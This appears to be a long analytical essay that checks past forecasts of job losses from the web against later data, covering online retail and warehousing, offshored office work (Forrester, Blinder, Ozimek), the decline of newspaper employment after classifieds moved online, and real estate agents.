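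Mandel and the four economists can both be right, because they measured different things. A fulfillment center can create more jobs nationally than it eliminates and still reduce the hours of nearby shop assistants. The dispute is mostly over which effect matters more, and for a forecast of net job loss, the national total does.

On that total, the evidence since 2017 supports Mandel. In BLS's payroll survey, warehousing and storage jobs rose from roughly half a million in 2000 to about 1.8 million in 2024, and courier and messenger jobs, which include parcel delivery, rose from about 600,000 to roughly a million. Retail lost about 240,000 jobs over the same period. Even if online selling caused only a quarter of the growth in warehousing and delivery, it would have created more jobs than retail lost. That is far fewer than the 3.6 million jobs retail would have added if it had grown as fast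 as the rest of the private sector, so the answer still depends on how much of that missing growth the web caused.

The gains may not last. In a 2022 article, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics describes how automation could make online orders cheaper and so increase the number of warehouse jobs, even as each warehouse needs fewer people. Once online sales stop growing, further automation would only cut jobs. Online sales are still growing, and in the second quarter of 2026 they were 12.2 percent higher than a year earlier.

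## Office work sent abroad over the internet: the forecasts of 2002 to 2007

Most of the new jobs in online shopping stayed in the United States because warehouses have to be within driving distance of customers, but much office work can be done from anywhere. By the early 2000s, a clerk in Bangalore could process an American insurance claim, answer an American's phone call or write code for an American bank for a much lower wage. Consultants and economists began to warn that millions of these jobs would move abroad over the internet rather than be automated by it.

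### How office work could leave

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the fullest account of how office work could move abroad. Economists had traditionally assumed that countries could trade anything that fits in a box, but not most services. In *Fear of Offshoring*, the long version of an essay he published in Foreign Affairs the next year, Blinder (2005) argued that services that could be delivered as digital information could now be traded too.

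He divided services into personal ones, which need face-to-face contact, and impersonal ones, which a worker can deliver electronically with little loss of quality. A job's group doesn't depend on how much education it requires. Taxi drivers and airline pilots both have to be present, while typists and security analysts don't. He expected better technology to keep moving jobs from the personal group to the impersonal one, and India and China were supplying more and more educated workers to do them.

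Nandan Nilekani, the head of the Indian firm Infosys, said that "everything you can send down a wire is up for grabs" (PBS, 2005).

### Forrester's 3.3 million jobs

In November 2002 Forrester, which also made many of the online shopping forecasts, predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. KDnuggets' *Forrester predicts 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore* (2002) puts the total wages for those jobs at $136 billion. That is about $41,000 a job, so the forecast covered more than call centers.

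In May 2004 Forrester raised its forecast of US jobs moved abroad by 2015 to 3.4 million, and its forecast for the end of 2005 from 588,000 to 830,000. Its analysts had surveyed companies, visited India and rated each kind of job by how automated it was and whether foreign workers had the skills. Office jobs made up 1.6 million of the 3.4 million and computing jobs 542,000, according to Management Issues' *US jobs exodus accelerating*.

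The forecast specifies a group of jobs, a number and a date, but it can't be checked against an official count of jobs moved abroad because none exists. Forrester's own figures allow a small check. Mahalingam reported that Forrester expected about 400,000 jobs to have moved by the end of 2003, but Forrester later counted 315,000. That first forecast was about 27 percent too high, yet Forrester raised the next one.

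In their 2004 paper *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, the trade economists Jagdish Bhagwati, Arvind Panagariya and T. N. Srinivasan counted the jobs gained abroad. Figures from India's software trade association showed 247,000 more people serving American clients in March 2004 than four years earlier. With other countries added, the economists put the total at no more than 90,000 new jobs a year. Forrester's estimates for 2000 to 2003 imply roughly 70,000 a year, so the two methods gave similar results for the recent past. To reach Forrester's forecast of 3.4 million by 2015, the pace would have had to rise to about 257,000 a year.

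Forrester's prediction is also unclear. Bhagwati and colleagues complained that Forrester never explained whether the United States would have 3.3 million fewer jobs or whether 3.3 million people would have to find different ones. They thought only the second was plausible. A job in India also need not have replaced an American one. Bhagwati's *Outsourcing often mischaracterised as evil and insidious* gives the example of a nursing home that wouldn't pay $2 a call for someone in the United States to remind patients to take their medicine, but might pay 25 cents a call for someone in India to do it.

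India's software and call-center industry employed several million people by 2015, many of them serving American clients. Forrester's forecast may therefore have been close on the amount of work done abroad for Americans, but there is no clear way to judge how accurate it was on the number of American jobs lost.

### Blinder's scores

Blinder thought the Forrester number "way too low". He first guessed that 42 to 56 million jobs could in principle move abroad, 14 million of them in manufacturing. He had classified whole industries at a time for that guess. In a second attempt, he went through the occupations one by one and concluded in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs were or would become potentially offshorable "within a decade or two".

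He and a research assistant read the descriptions of 817 occupations in O*NET, a database developed for the Labor Department. They first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues or equipment, and if so, whether the whole work unit had to stay in the country. They used the answers to sort the occupations into four groups.

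| Where the work has to be done | Score | Examples | Jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost anywhere | 76–100 | Data entry keyers, programmers, telemarketers | 8.2 million |
| In a unit that could move abroad | 51–75 | Factory workers, accountants, order clerks | 20.7 million |
| In a unit that must stay in the US | 26–50 | Shipping clerks, travel agents, file clerks | 8.8 million |
| At a particular place in the US | 0–25 | Child care workers, doctors, taxi drivers | 92.6 million |

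Within a group, jobs got lower scores if O*NET rated activities such as selling or caring for people as important to them. Financial analysts got 76 and sales managers 26. The scores only rank occupations, and Blinder warned against reading them as probabilities. A job with a score of 100 isn't twice as likely to move abroad as one with 50.

The percentage depends on which groups are counted. The top two groups contain 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2 percent of the total. Adding the whole third group gives 37.8 million, or 29.0 percent. Blinder's best guess was 26 to 29 percent. These figures include almost all factory jobs, and companies had been moving factories abroad for decades without the web. Only 6 percent of American jobs were in the top group, where the web mattered most.

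Blinder admitted that his scores were subjective, and he tested them. He first built a mechanical index from five O*NET ratings, but its ranking of the occupations was very different from his own (a rank correlation of 0.16), and it classed telemarketers as hard to move abroad. He then hired a human resources professional to score the same occupations without seeing his results. He and the professional agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 percent.

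Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.735 − 0.525) ÷ (1 − 0.525) = 0.44

Blinder reported a kappa (a measure of agreement between raters) of 0.79, but the counts and formula in his paper give 0.44. That is moderate agreement, so his estimates of the share of offshorable jobs deserve more doubt than he gave them. Smith, in *A replication study of Alan Blinder's "How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?"*, reports a similar exercise in which Harvard business students put that share at anywhere from 21 to 42 percent.

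### How exposure became a forecast

Blinder wrote in his 2007 abstract, "I make no estimate of how many jobs will actually be offshored." He expected only a fraction of the exposed jobs to move abroad, because the United States still had steel and textile workers after decades of foreign competition.

Other writers turned Blinder's estimates of jobs that could be done abroad into forecasts of jobs that would be lost. ITIF's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), a critique from a Washington think tank, described his essay as predicting that one in three American jobs would probably go overseas. In March 2007 the Wall Street Journal led its front page with a story on economists' doubts about free trade, including Blinder's. A blog post about that story, Fairer Globalization's *Alan Blinder reconsiders free trade* (2007), said that the new technology might put 40 million Americans out of work over 20 years.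 The Indian newspaper DNA called his figures "job-loss estimates".

Blinder forecast the direction of change, though not its precise size. In a footnote to the long version of his essay, he wrote that a generation or two later "only a small minority of U.S. jobs will still be offshorable", because the rest would already have left. He also expected the exposed occupations' share of employment to "shrink dramatically", though he didn't expect mass unemployment.

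In his 2007 paper, he also found almost no correlation between his offshorability scores and the growth that BLS projected for each occupation from 2004 to 2014. He suggested that BLS might be too optimistic about the most offshorable jobs.

### What the critics said

Trade economists objected mainly to the alarm. Mankiw (2007), in *Blinder on Offshoring*, pointed out that the kinds of jobs that can leave the United States can also move there, since Americans sell services over the internet too. Bhagwati (2009), in *Does the US Need a new trade policy?*, argued that Blinder had shown only that more services had become tradable and therefore "vulnerable".

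In 2004 Bhagwati and colleagues called the number of jobs outsourced each year "minuscule" and forecast that it would stay that way for a decade. Even Forrester's figures implied a loss of at most 300,000 jobs a year, about half a percent of the jobs in the affected occupations. They also expected cheap foreign labor to create some American jobs. A Virginia software company, for example, could afford a genetics project only because its Indian subsidiary did most of the coding, and it ended up with six engineers in the United States for each one in India. One successful company is weak evidence about the whole economy, but the example shows why counting jobs in India overstates American losses.

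### Ozimek's test

Twelve years after Blinder published his scores, Adam Ozimek matched them to Census Bureau employment data for 414 occupations in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019). He found no relationship between an occupation's score and its growth over the following decade. The result was the same whether or not he gave large occupations more weight, and when he dropped the occupations that Blinder had not scored individually.

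Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* quotes a New York Times report on Ozimek's findings. He had data for 26 of the occupations that Blinder considered highly offshorable. Fifteen had grown and 11 had shrunk, and the 26 together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Blinder's second group had gained more than 1.5 million.

The share of Americans working at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations with Blinder's highest scores. He had correctly identified work that could leave the office, but employers often let the same people do it from home or hired others elsewhere in the country.

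Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, a website where companies hire remote freelancers, and Upwork benefits if Americans think well of remote work. His main test doesn't use the company's data, so anyone can repeat it with Blinder's scores and the Census figures. His claim that Americans compete well for remote work is less well supported, because it relies on Upwork's records. American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, but Americans may still have been fewer than half of those hired, and companies that use the site may not be typical.

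The test also can't show how many jobs moved. Employers can move 100,000 of an occupation's jobs abroad and the occupation can still grow if demand for its work rises fast enough, as demand for software did. Ozimek varied how he weighted and matched the occupations, but none of the variations he describes allowed for other causes of growth. His results are evidence against the 40 million figure and against Blinder's suggestion that the most exposed occupations would grow more slowly. However, Blinder's "decade or two" runs to 2027, and Ozimek's data stop after the first decade.

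### Losses that job counts miss

Employment in an occupation can hold steady while its workers suffer a lot of harm. In *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2017) studied American white-collar workers from 1996 to 2007, when service imports from China and India were rising. They used a government survey of the services companies buy abroad, matched each service to the occupation that performs it, and followed individual workers from one March to the next.

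Over ten years, rising imports increased moves into lower-paying occupations by 16 percent. They also pushed enough people into unemployment to raise the white-collar unemployment rate from 3.0 to as much as 3.9 percent. People who stayed in their occupation earned only 2.3 percent less as a result. Those who moved to a lower-paying occupation earned 15 percent less, and those who became unemployed earned 43 percent less.

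These results are compatible with Ozimek's, and not only because the two studies cover different decades. Ozimek counted how many people each occupation employed, while Liu and Trefler followed people who had to leave. Automation may have affected the same occupations at the same time as imports, which would make offshoring look more harmful than it was. But Liu and Trefler tested for distortions in the import figures and found that they made little difference.

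On this evidence, Bhagwati's side was right about total employment but worried too little about the harm to individual workers, though their paper did support extending government help to people who lost jobs to offshoring.

Offshoring could also hold down pay without moving any jobs, because an employer can threaten to move them. EPI's *Characteristics of offshorable jobs* makes this argument, which Ozimek's test doesn't address. The evidence is mixed. Blinder found that the 5.7 million most offshorable jobs paid about 14 percent less in 2004 than the workers' education would predict. But Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed workers and found that how easily a job could be moved abroad was not linked to its pay or its risk of layoff.

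### Data entry and other jobs at the top of the list

Blinder gave data entry keyers a score of 100, telemarketers 95 and typists 94. From 2004 to 2025, the number of data entry keyers fell by 56 percent and the number of typists by 74 percent. The number of telemarketers fell by 83 percent from 2004 to 2024. The later counts include the self-employed and the earlier ones don't, so the true falls were probably a little larger.

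The scores would have been a useful warning to avoid these jobs. Web forms, office software and call blocking probably eliminated more of them than competition from abroad did, though the counts don't show how much of the work moved abroad.

Programmers also scored 100, and actuaries, whose numbers grew, scored 96. Blinder was measuring whether work could be sent over a wire, and an actuary's forecasts can be sent that way just as a typed form can. His scores were not designed to measure demand, and companies wanted more actuaries and fewer typists. The two-point difference between those occupations would not have helped a person choose between them.

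### Since 2020

The pandemic gave companies years of practice in managing staff remotely, which removed one obstacle to hiring abroad. Office industries such as banking, software, consulting and law added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 but lost an average of 191,000 a year in the three years to early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

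The timing would fit a revival of offshoring, but it also fits the explanations Axios gives. Companies had hired too many people during and after the pandemic, and they were standardizing work and automating parts of it, increasingly with AI. Standardized work is easier both to send abroad and to automate, so the fall in employment alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A study like Liu and Trefler's that matched service imports to occupations after 2020 could estimate this.

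Richard Baldwin, a trade economist in Geneva, argues in Time that AI and remote outsourcing will together sharply reduce white-collar employment, at least until people find new kinds of work. Like Blinder's footnote, the forecast gives a direction but no number or date.

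## Newspapers and other media: forecasts and outcomes since the 1990s

Newspapers lost jobs mainly because the web took away the advertising that paid their staff. Few of the jobs went to workers abroad. Negroponte predicted that people would get their newspapers over the internet, and Stoll mocked the idea, but they were arguing about readers, who supplied only a small part of newspapers' revenue.

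### How a newspaper made its money

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, broke down American newspapers' accounts in *Newspaper economics* (2010). Advertising brought in 80 percent of revenue and readers 20 percent. Half of the advertising money came from local shops. Most of the rest came from classifieds, the small paid notices for jobs, houses and used cars, which made up 32 percent of revenue. Printing and delivery cost 52 percent of revenue and journalism 14 percent.

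Newspapers could lose readers for a long time without much financial harm. Daily circulation fell from 62.3 million in 1990 to 43.4 million in 2010, but the Tow Center for Digital Journalism notes that the mainstream news business's revenue held steady or grew for years while its audience shrank. Most cities had only one daily paper, and a local car dealer had few other ways to reach buyers. In 1997 publicly traded newspaper companies had an average operating margin of 19.5 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for American manufacturers, according to Nieman Reports' *Newspapers Arrive at Economic Crossroads*.

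Newspapers had come to depend more on classifieds, which grew from 18 percent of their advertising revenue in 1950 to 40 percent in 2000, according to the journalism professor Philip Meyer in *The Elite Newspaper of the Future* (2008). The web could improve on classifieds more easily than on other kinds of advertising, because a website can sort thousands of apartments by price.

### Splitting the classifieds from the news

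Philip Evans and Tom Wurster of the Boston Consulting Group explained the danger early. *Strategy and the New Economics of Information*, a 1997 summary of their argument, said that companies had to choose between sending a detailed message to a few people and a simple one to many, because detail required a salesperson or some other costly channel. Electronic networks were removing that trade-off. Once information could travel without its physical carrier, they predicted, businesses that had stayed together only because they shared the carrier would separate, and each would face its own competitors.

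A newspaper fits this description because its classifieds and reporting share little except a printing press and delivery trucks. By 2000 Evans and Wurster had applied the idea to newspapers, writing that classifieds brought in about 40 percent of revenue but accounted for only 10 percent of costs, and that most papers couldn't survive without them.

Their 40 percent looks a little high, since Meyer's 40 percent is a share of advertising revenue, equal to Varian's 32 percent of all revenue. The conclusion still holds. A paper with $100 million in revenue and the 1997 margin would have costs of $80.5 million. Without classifieds, its revenue would fall to $68 million but its costs only to about $72.5 million, turning a $19.5 million profit into a loss of about $4.5 million.

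Evans and Wurster gave no date and no number of jobs, so their forecast can't be checked for size or timing. They were right about the cause, but very few people in the business acted on it. The economist Arnold Kling wrote in *Arguing in My Spare Time, No. 4.24* that newspapers had already lost the online classified business to eBay, Realtor.com and the jobs site Monster.com. But in 2000 newspapers sold more help-wanted ads than ever, and a former chairman of their trade association later told the American Journalism Review that such a good year could make publishers complacent.

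In *Newly Vulnerable Markets in an Age of Pure Information Products*, Clemons, Gu and Lang (2002) asked whether newspapers might also lose their writers. They compared newspapers with record companies, whose stars could by then sell directly to fans. They didn't expect reporters to compete with their own papers this way, though they saw other possible rivals. They were largely right for about the next fifteen years.

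### Forecasts of the end of newspapers

The best-known date for the death of newspapers, 2043, comes from a misreading of Meyer's 2004 book *The Vanishing Newspaper*. Meyer had looked at the share of American adults who read a paper every day, and a straight line through the recent decline in that share reached zero in April 2043. A leading article in The Economist, reprinted by NewsWatch as *Who killed the newspaper?* (2006), presented this as a calculation of when "newsprint dies in America".

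Meyer hadn't meant that. He replied in 2008 that the industry would collapse long before only one reader was left, and that straight-line trends don't last. In 2005 his university's magazine, Endeavors, had correctly reported the date as the point papers would reach if they kept losing readers at the same rate. Meyer thought his real mistake was underestimating how fast the internet would damage newspapers. He was "ashamed" that his book didn't mention Craig Newmark, the founder of the classifieds site Craigslist.

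The Economist made its own forecast in the same article, that half of the rich world's general newspapers might fold "over the next few decades". The word "might" makes the forecast hard to score, but it includes a number and a rough date and looks reasonable so far. Northwestern University researchers counted about 8,900 US newspapers in 2005 and about 5,600 in 2024. In 2011 The Economist called its 2006 cover "perhaps, a little premature" in an article that the Goldstein Report reprinted as *American newspapers are in trouble*. By then American newspapers had lost 31 percent of their jobs in five years.

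Much bolder forecasts came with the financial crisis, when advertising collapsed and the weaker papers in Denver, Seattle and several other cities stopped printing. Marc Edge's *Greatly Exaggerated* (2014) collects many of them. The futurist Ross Dawson's *Newspaper Extinction Timeline* (2010) gave an extinction date for newspapers in each of several dozen countries.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
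|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Ballmer, head of Microsoft | 2008 | No printed newspapers or magazines by 2018 | Wrong |
| Michael Wolff, Vanity Fair columnist | 2009 | 80 percent of newspapers gone in about 18 months | Wrong |
| Time magazine's website | 2009 | Eight of the 50 largest US dailies could close within 18 months | None of the ten it listed closed |
| Alan Jacobson, newspaper designer | 2009 | Printing on Sundays only within five years, and none within ten | Wrong |
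| Ross Dawson | 2010 | Printed newspapers insignificant in the US by 2017 | Wrong |
| Jeffrey Cole, University of Southern California | About 2009 | Newspapers have 20 to 25 years left | Due around 2030 |

In *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, Dawson calls his predicted date for the extinction of American newspapers "demonstrably wrong" but thinks many of his later dates gave newspapers too long. For example, he had expected Chinese newspapers to grow for years, but newspaper advertising there had reportedly just fallen by 40 percent in a year.

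Forecasters from 2008 to 2010 assumed that falling revenue would force newspapers to close. Revenue did collapse, but many publishers laid off most of their staff and kept printing.

### Forecasts that the web would save newspapers

Many others expected the internet to help the news business. The Columbia Journalism Review, replying to The Economist in 2006, called the internet "a big part of the solution". InternetNews reported a view that online classifieds would help printed papers thrive. NewsWatch's *Newspapers are dying, but the news is thriving* (2006) pointed out that the Washington Post's website had 65 editorial jobs, nearly as many as the printed paper had just lost through buyouts.

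Growth rates seemed to support these forecasts. According to NewsWatch's *More media, less news* (2006), advertising on American newspapers' websites brought in $613 million in the first quarter of 2006, 35 percent more than a year earlier. Print and online advertising together brought in $11 billion. If print had stayed flat and online advertising had kept growing by 35 percent a year, the two would have been equal by about 2015.

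Neither happened. Print advertising fell by more than half in five years, and newspapers' online advertising stopped growing after the recession. The economist David S. Evans told the Federal Trade Commission that moving readers online cut revenue so sharply because online ads sold for much less and readers barely looked at them, since print readers of the New York Times spent about 16 minutes on it and online readers spent 68 seconds. Columbia Magazine had been more accurate than the optimists. When online ads were about 6 percent of most newspapers' revenue, it reported that nobody expected them ever to bring in as much as print ads then did.

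### What BLS projected for reporters and printers

Braddock's 1999 projections for BLS covered several occupations that depended on newspapers, though BLS did not forecast the end of newspapers themselves. The table compares the projections with BLS's later counts for 2008, which are approximate because the categories changed in 2000.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1998 | Projected for 2008 | Later count for 2008 |
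|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters and news analysts | 67,000 | 68,000 (+2.8%) | About 69,000 |
| Typesetting machine operators | 13,000 | 5,000 (−59.8%) | No separate count |
| Printing press operators | 225,000 | 225,000 (+0.2%) | Just under 200,000 |
| Desktop publishing specialists | 26,000 | 44,000 (+72.6%) | About 26,000 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that typesetting machine operators would have the steepest decline of more than 500 occupations. It was right that their numbers would fall, but it later merged them into a wider group of workers who prepare pages for printing, so the size of the decline can't be checked. The decline came from office software that let editors and designers lay out pages themselves, not from the web.

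BLS expected that same software to create 19,000 jobs for desktop publishing specialists, but it created no net jobs. The software that had replaced typesetters soon became easy enough for designers and editors to use in their own jobs. By 2023, fewer than 10,000 people worked as desktop publishers.

The projection for reporters was almost exactly right, but it would have misled anyone who used it to choose a career. As with bank tellers, employment stayed level for the ten years of the projection and fell soon afterward. Reporters began losing jobs quickly after 2008, and by 2024 BLS counted only about 50,000.

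### What happened to the jobs

The industry count includes newspapers' printers, drivers and advertising staff. FRED's *Employment for Information*, a BLS series that includes the self-employed, shows that count falling every year since 2000.

| Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 490,600 | 459,000 | −0.7% |
| 2000–2007 | 459,000 | 363,700 | −3.3% |
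| 2007–2010 | 363,700 | 266,600 | −9.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 266,600 | 145,000 | −6.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 145,000 | 82,200 | −9.0% |

The newspaper industry had lost 83 percent of its 1990 jobs by 2025. Employment fell 8 percent in the last year of that period, to 78,800 jobs in December 2025, according to BLS payroll figures in Report Earth's *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*. The Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists early in 2026. Vertical IQ's *Newspaper Publishers* reports that industry employment rose slightly in the first seven months of 2026, but that is too short a time to call it a recovery. Magazine publishers have lost a smaller proportion of their jobs since 1990 than newspapers have.

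Newsrooms shrank more slowly than the rest of the industry. The editors' association counted 43,000 journalists at daily papers in 1978 and a peak of 56,900 in 1990. The Pew Research Center, which used BLS data and included weeklies, counted about 71,000 newspaper newsroom employees in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, a fall of 57 percent. Newspaper publishers as a whole lost 64 percent of their jobs over the same years.

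The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special edition of BLS data for Newspaper Week* (2024) lists 15,250 reporters, 14,670 editors and 1,220 photographers employed by newspaper publishers in May 2023, which adds up to about 31,100 people. This total probably includes some journalists whom Pew left out, because BLS now counts online-only publishers as newspapers and Pew had counted them separately. The apparent halt in newsroom job losses may therefore reflect this difference in counting. Newspapers also employed 3,720 press operators, about one for every eight reporters and editors.

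Counts of writers by occupation give a different impression. According to MediaPost, the Washington Post used census data to argue that the number of journalists had stayed roughly flat, and found that the number of writers and authors had grown from about 100,000 in 1990 to more than 200,000. MediaPost didn't believe that the number of journalists had held steady, because so many publications had closed. The count may still be accurate, since someone who leaves a newspaper to write for a university or a company can still tell the census that he is a journalist.

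Online publishers created jobs, but fewer than newspapers lost. Employment in "internet publishing and broadcasting" rose from about 30,000 in 1990 to nearly 198,000 in March 2016, while newspaper employment fell from 458,000 to 183,000, according to infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016). The online gain equaled about three-fifths of the newspaper loss, but the category also includes search engines and social networks, which hire mostly engineers and salespeople. Pew counted about 18,000 newsroom employees at online-only news publishers in 2020, up from 7,400 in 2008. That gain equaled about a quarter of the 40,000 newsroom jobs that newspapers lost in those years.

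### What Craigslist did

Newmark started Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995, and most of its ads were free. It expanded to other cities at different times, so economists could compare places with and without it, as Chava and colleagues did with fulfillment centers.

*Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), by the business professors Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu, followed about 1,000 newspapers from 2000 to 2007. It compared those that relied heavily on classified ads with those that didn't, before and after Craigslist arrived. The newspapers that relied more on classifieds cut their classified rates in response by about a fifth relative to the others.

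While classifieds were profitable, newspapers had good reason to keep subscription prices low, because each extra reader made their ads worth more. Once classifieds earned less, each reader was worth less too, and the newspapers raised subscription prices by 3.3 percent, according to NYU Stern's summary of the study. Circulation fell by 4.4 percent. With fewer readers, the newspapers had to cut their rates for display ads, the larger ads that shops buy, by 3.1 percent.

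Seamans and Zhu estimated that people saved about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007 by advertising on Craigslist instead of in newspapers. That averages about $625 million a year, or 3 percent of the $19.6 billion that newspapers earned from classifieds in 2000, although MediaPost's *Craigslist Costs Local Newspapers $5 Billion In Lost Ad Revs* presented it as a huge loss. Craigslist was therefore only a small part of the problem. Specialized sites for jobs, cars and houses took far more revenue, and because they took it nationwide, a comparison between cities can't measure their effect.

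Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, studied newspaper jobs directly. They used Craigslist's arrival in different US counties between 1995 and 2009 to compare papers that had relied heavily on classified ads with papers that had relied on them less. After Craigslist arrived, the more reliant papers cut newsroom and management staff, and they cut politics editors the most. The study found that these papers then lost readers, and that online reading didn't make up for the loss.

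This is strong evidence that the web eliminated journalists' jobs by taking advertising from newspapers rather than by automating reporting. However, Craigslist tended to open first in large cities where many people were already online, and papers there might have struggled anyway. Comparing papers by their reliance on classifieds reduces that problem, but doesn't remove it if big-city papers also relied on classifieds more.

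### The recession and the owners' debts

William Dean Singleton, who ran the MediaNews Group newspaper chain, said in 2008 that at least 60 percent of the industry's revenue problem was due to an ordinary recession. The newspaper analyst Alan Mutter replied in *It's not the stupid economy, newspapers* (2008), a post on his blog Newsosaur, that a weak economy should have hurt all media about equally, and it hadn't.

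The recession explains some of the timing. Classified revenue fell by two-thirds between 2006 and 2010, according to industry figures reported by BLOX Digital, and jobs disappeared about three times as fast from 2007 to 2010 as in the seven years before. Fewer firms were hiring and fewer people were selling houses. At the start of 2010, after help-wanted advertising had fallen by nearly two-thirds in one year, an analyst writing for Poynter (2010) expected some of it to return as the economy recovered.

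That was a fair test of Singleton's view, and the advertising didn't return. Help-wanted ads had brought in $8.7 billion in 2000 and were on course for $723 million in 2010, less than in 2009. Newspaper jobs kept falling through the next nine years of economic growth. The recession probably made employers and car dealers switch to the web a few years sooner.

Many owners had also borrowed heavily to buy newspapers just before the crash. Edge reports that the Tribune Company, publisher of the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times, went bankrupt in 2008 with $13 billion of debt, and that Singleton's company soon followed. Two Philadelphia papers that sold for $562 million in 2006 sold for $55 million in 2012. Edge checked the annual reports of all 16 publicly traded newspaper companies in the United States and Canada and found that none had made an operating loss in any year from 2006,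 even in the recession. This suggests that companies made some of the layoffs to pay lenders and protect profits.

Debt can't be the main cause of the job losses, though, because bankruptcy wiped out much of the debt by about 2012 and the industry has since lost another two-thirds of its jobs. Canadian newspapers' revenue fell by about a quarter when American newspapers' revenue fell by half or more, which suggests that the American crisis was worse than it had to be.

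Edge concluded that the death of newspapers was a myth and that charging online readers might let papers thrive. He was right that most wouldn't close soon. But the companies he studied had stayed profitable by laying people off, so their profits were a poor guide to employment. Newspaper jobs fell by 61 percent between 2014, when his book appeared, and 2025.

### Were the forecasters too cautious?

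Forecasters during the financial crisis were far too pessimistic about whether newspapers would survive. Most forecasters made no predictions about newspaper jobs, and those who did underestimated the losses. Industry employment fell from 397,200 in 2004 to 210,900 in 2014. Extrapolating from the previous decade would have given about 342,000, 62 percent too high. Someone who had read Meyer's book and expected readership to decline steadily until the 2040s would have been no better prepared for the job losses.

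Newspapers did shrink, unlike shops, where Rifkin and others predicted a collapse that never came. Evans and Wurster, Kling, and Meyer all predicted the decline and identified its cause, but their forecasts of its size and timing were wrong or can't be scored. The decline was slow for about a decade after the web arrived, because advertisers switched gradually and 2000 was a boom year. It was then much faster than the trend implied, because printing and delivery costs hardly fell when advertisers left.

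## Jobs that were expected to vanish and did not, and jobs nobody forecast

People who argue that the web destroyed middlemen usually cite travel agents, whom they remember because the occupation declined. Choosing examples this way makes old forecasts look more accurate than they were. A fairer test starts with a list that a forecaster wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

In a 1994 article preserved by Elon University, Larry Press, a California professor of computer information systems, named three "market-making businesses" that might disappear if online shopping grew large: real estate listings, travel agencies, and brokers of securities and commodities. He wrote "may" and gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast strictly. Of the three occupations closest to his list, only travel agents declined in number. Insurance agents, whom other forecasters expected the web to replace, also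 grew in number.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1998 | BLS projection for 2008 | Latest count | Change since 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate brokers and agents | 347,000 | 382,000 (+9.8%) | 532,200 (2024) | +53% |
| Insurance sales agents | 387,000 | 396,000 (+2.2%) | 572,600 (2025) | +48% |
| Securities and financial services sales agents | 303,000 | 427,000 (+41.0%) | 514,500 (2024) | +70% |

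The latest counts come from three pages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide, *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents*, *Insurance Sales Agents* and *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents*. The three occupations together gained about 580,000 jobs, while travel agents lost about 76,500. Total employment rose by only about a fifth over the same period, though the comparisons are approximate because the categories changed in 2000.

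### Real estate agents

Baen and Guttery (1996) made the most detailed forecast in *The Coming Downsizing in Real Estate*. They argued that agents could charge 6 to 7 percent of a home's price because agents controlled the Multiple Listing Service, the shared database of homes for sale. Once buyers and sellers could get that information free online, agents would lose that pricing power. They expected the number of people and firms involved in a sale to fall from more than 16 to about five, with insurers bidding for the homeowner's policy over the internet. They also predicted a gradual fall in the number of agents and a shift from percentage commissions to fixed fees.

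The Los Angeles Times' *For Sale by Web* reported in May 1998 that Guttery expected commissions to drop to 3.5 percent in ten years and thought buyers' closing costs would fall from about $1,700 to as little as $550. The newspaper wrote that the web could eliminate hundreds of thousands of real estate jobs.

The forecast was wrong about both the direction of employment and commissions. Early Indications (2006), a newsletter that looked back at the forecast, reported that American sellers still generally paid 6 percent, compared with 2 percent in Britain. In June 2007, a year before Guttery's date, Evolution Shift's *Disintermediation* (2007) still predicted the end of the 6 percent commission.

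Yet Baen and Guttery were right that listing information would become public, and it did so quickly. By May 1998 the website sponsored by the National Association of Realtors had more than 1.1 million listings, about 85 percent of the homes for sale in the country. Agents had already lost most of their control over who could see the listings, but they kept a good deal of control over how a home got into the database and how the buyer's agent got paid.

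A seller's commission normally went half to the seller's agent and half to the buyer's. The Los Angeles Times described a New Jersey broker, Tom Fischer, who would list a home for $500 to $1,000 and negotiate the sale for another $500. But he still promised the buyer's agent the full 3 percent. On a $300,000 house, that came to at most $10,500:

$1,000 + $500 + (3% × $300,000) = $10,500, or 3.5 percent of the price

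Guttery's predicted rate was already available in 1998. Most of the remaining commission went to the buyer's agent. A discount broker was afraid to cut that share because agents might take their buyers to other houses.

Percentage commissions also make employment a poor measure of how much work the web eliminated. When house prices rise, agents earn more per sale, and more people are tempted to become agents. A license requires some courses and an exam, and more than half of agents are self-employed, so many don't need an employer to hire them. According to FRED, the number of full-time employed agents rose from 325,000 in 2000 to 489,000 in 2005, during a housing boom and as buyers were learning to search online. The web could have cut the hours needed for each sale while the number of agents grew.

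Commission rules can't be the whole explanation, however, because British sellers paid about a third as much in commission and still used agents. A home is a rare and very expensive purchase, and most people have little practice at buying one. Agents also set prices, show homes, negotiate and make sure both sides keep to the contract, none of which a listing website does.

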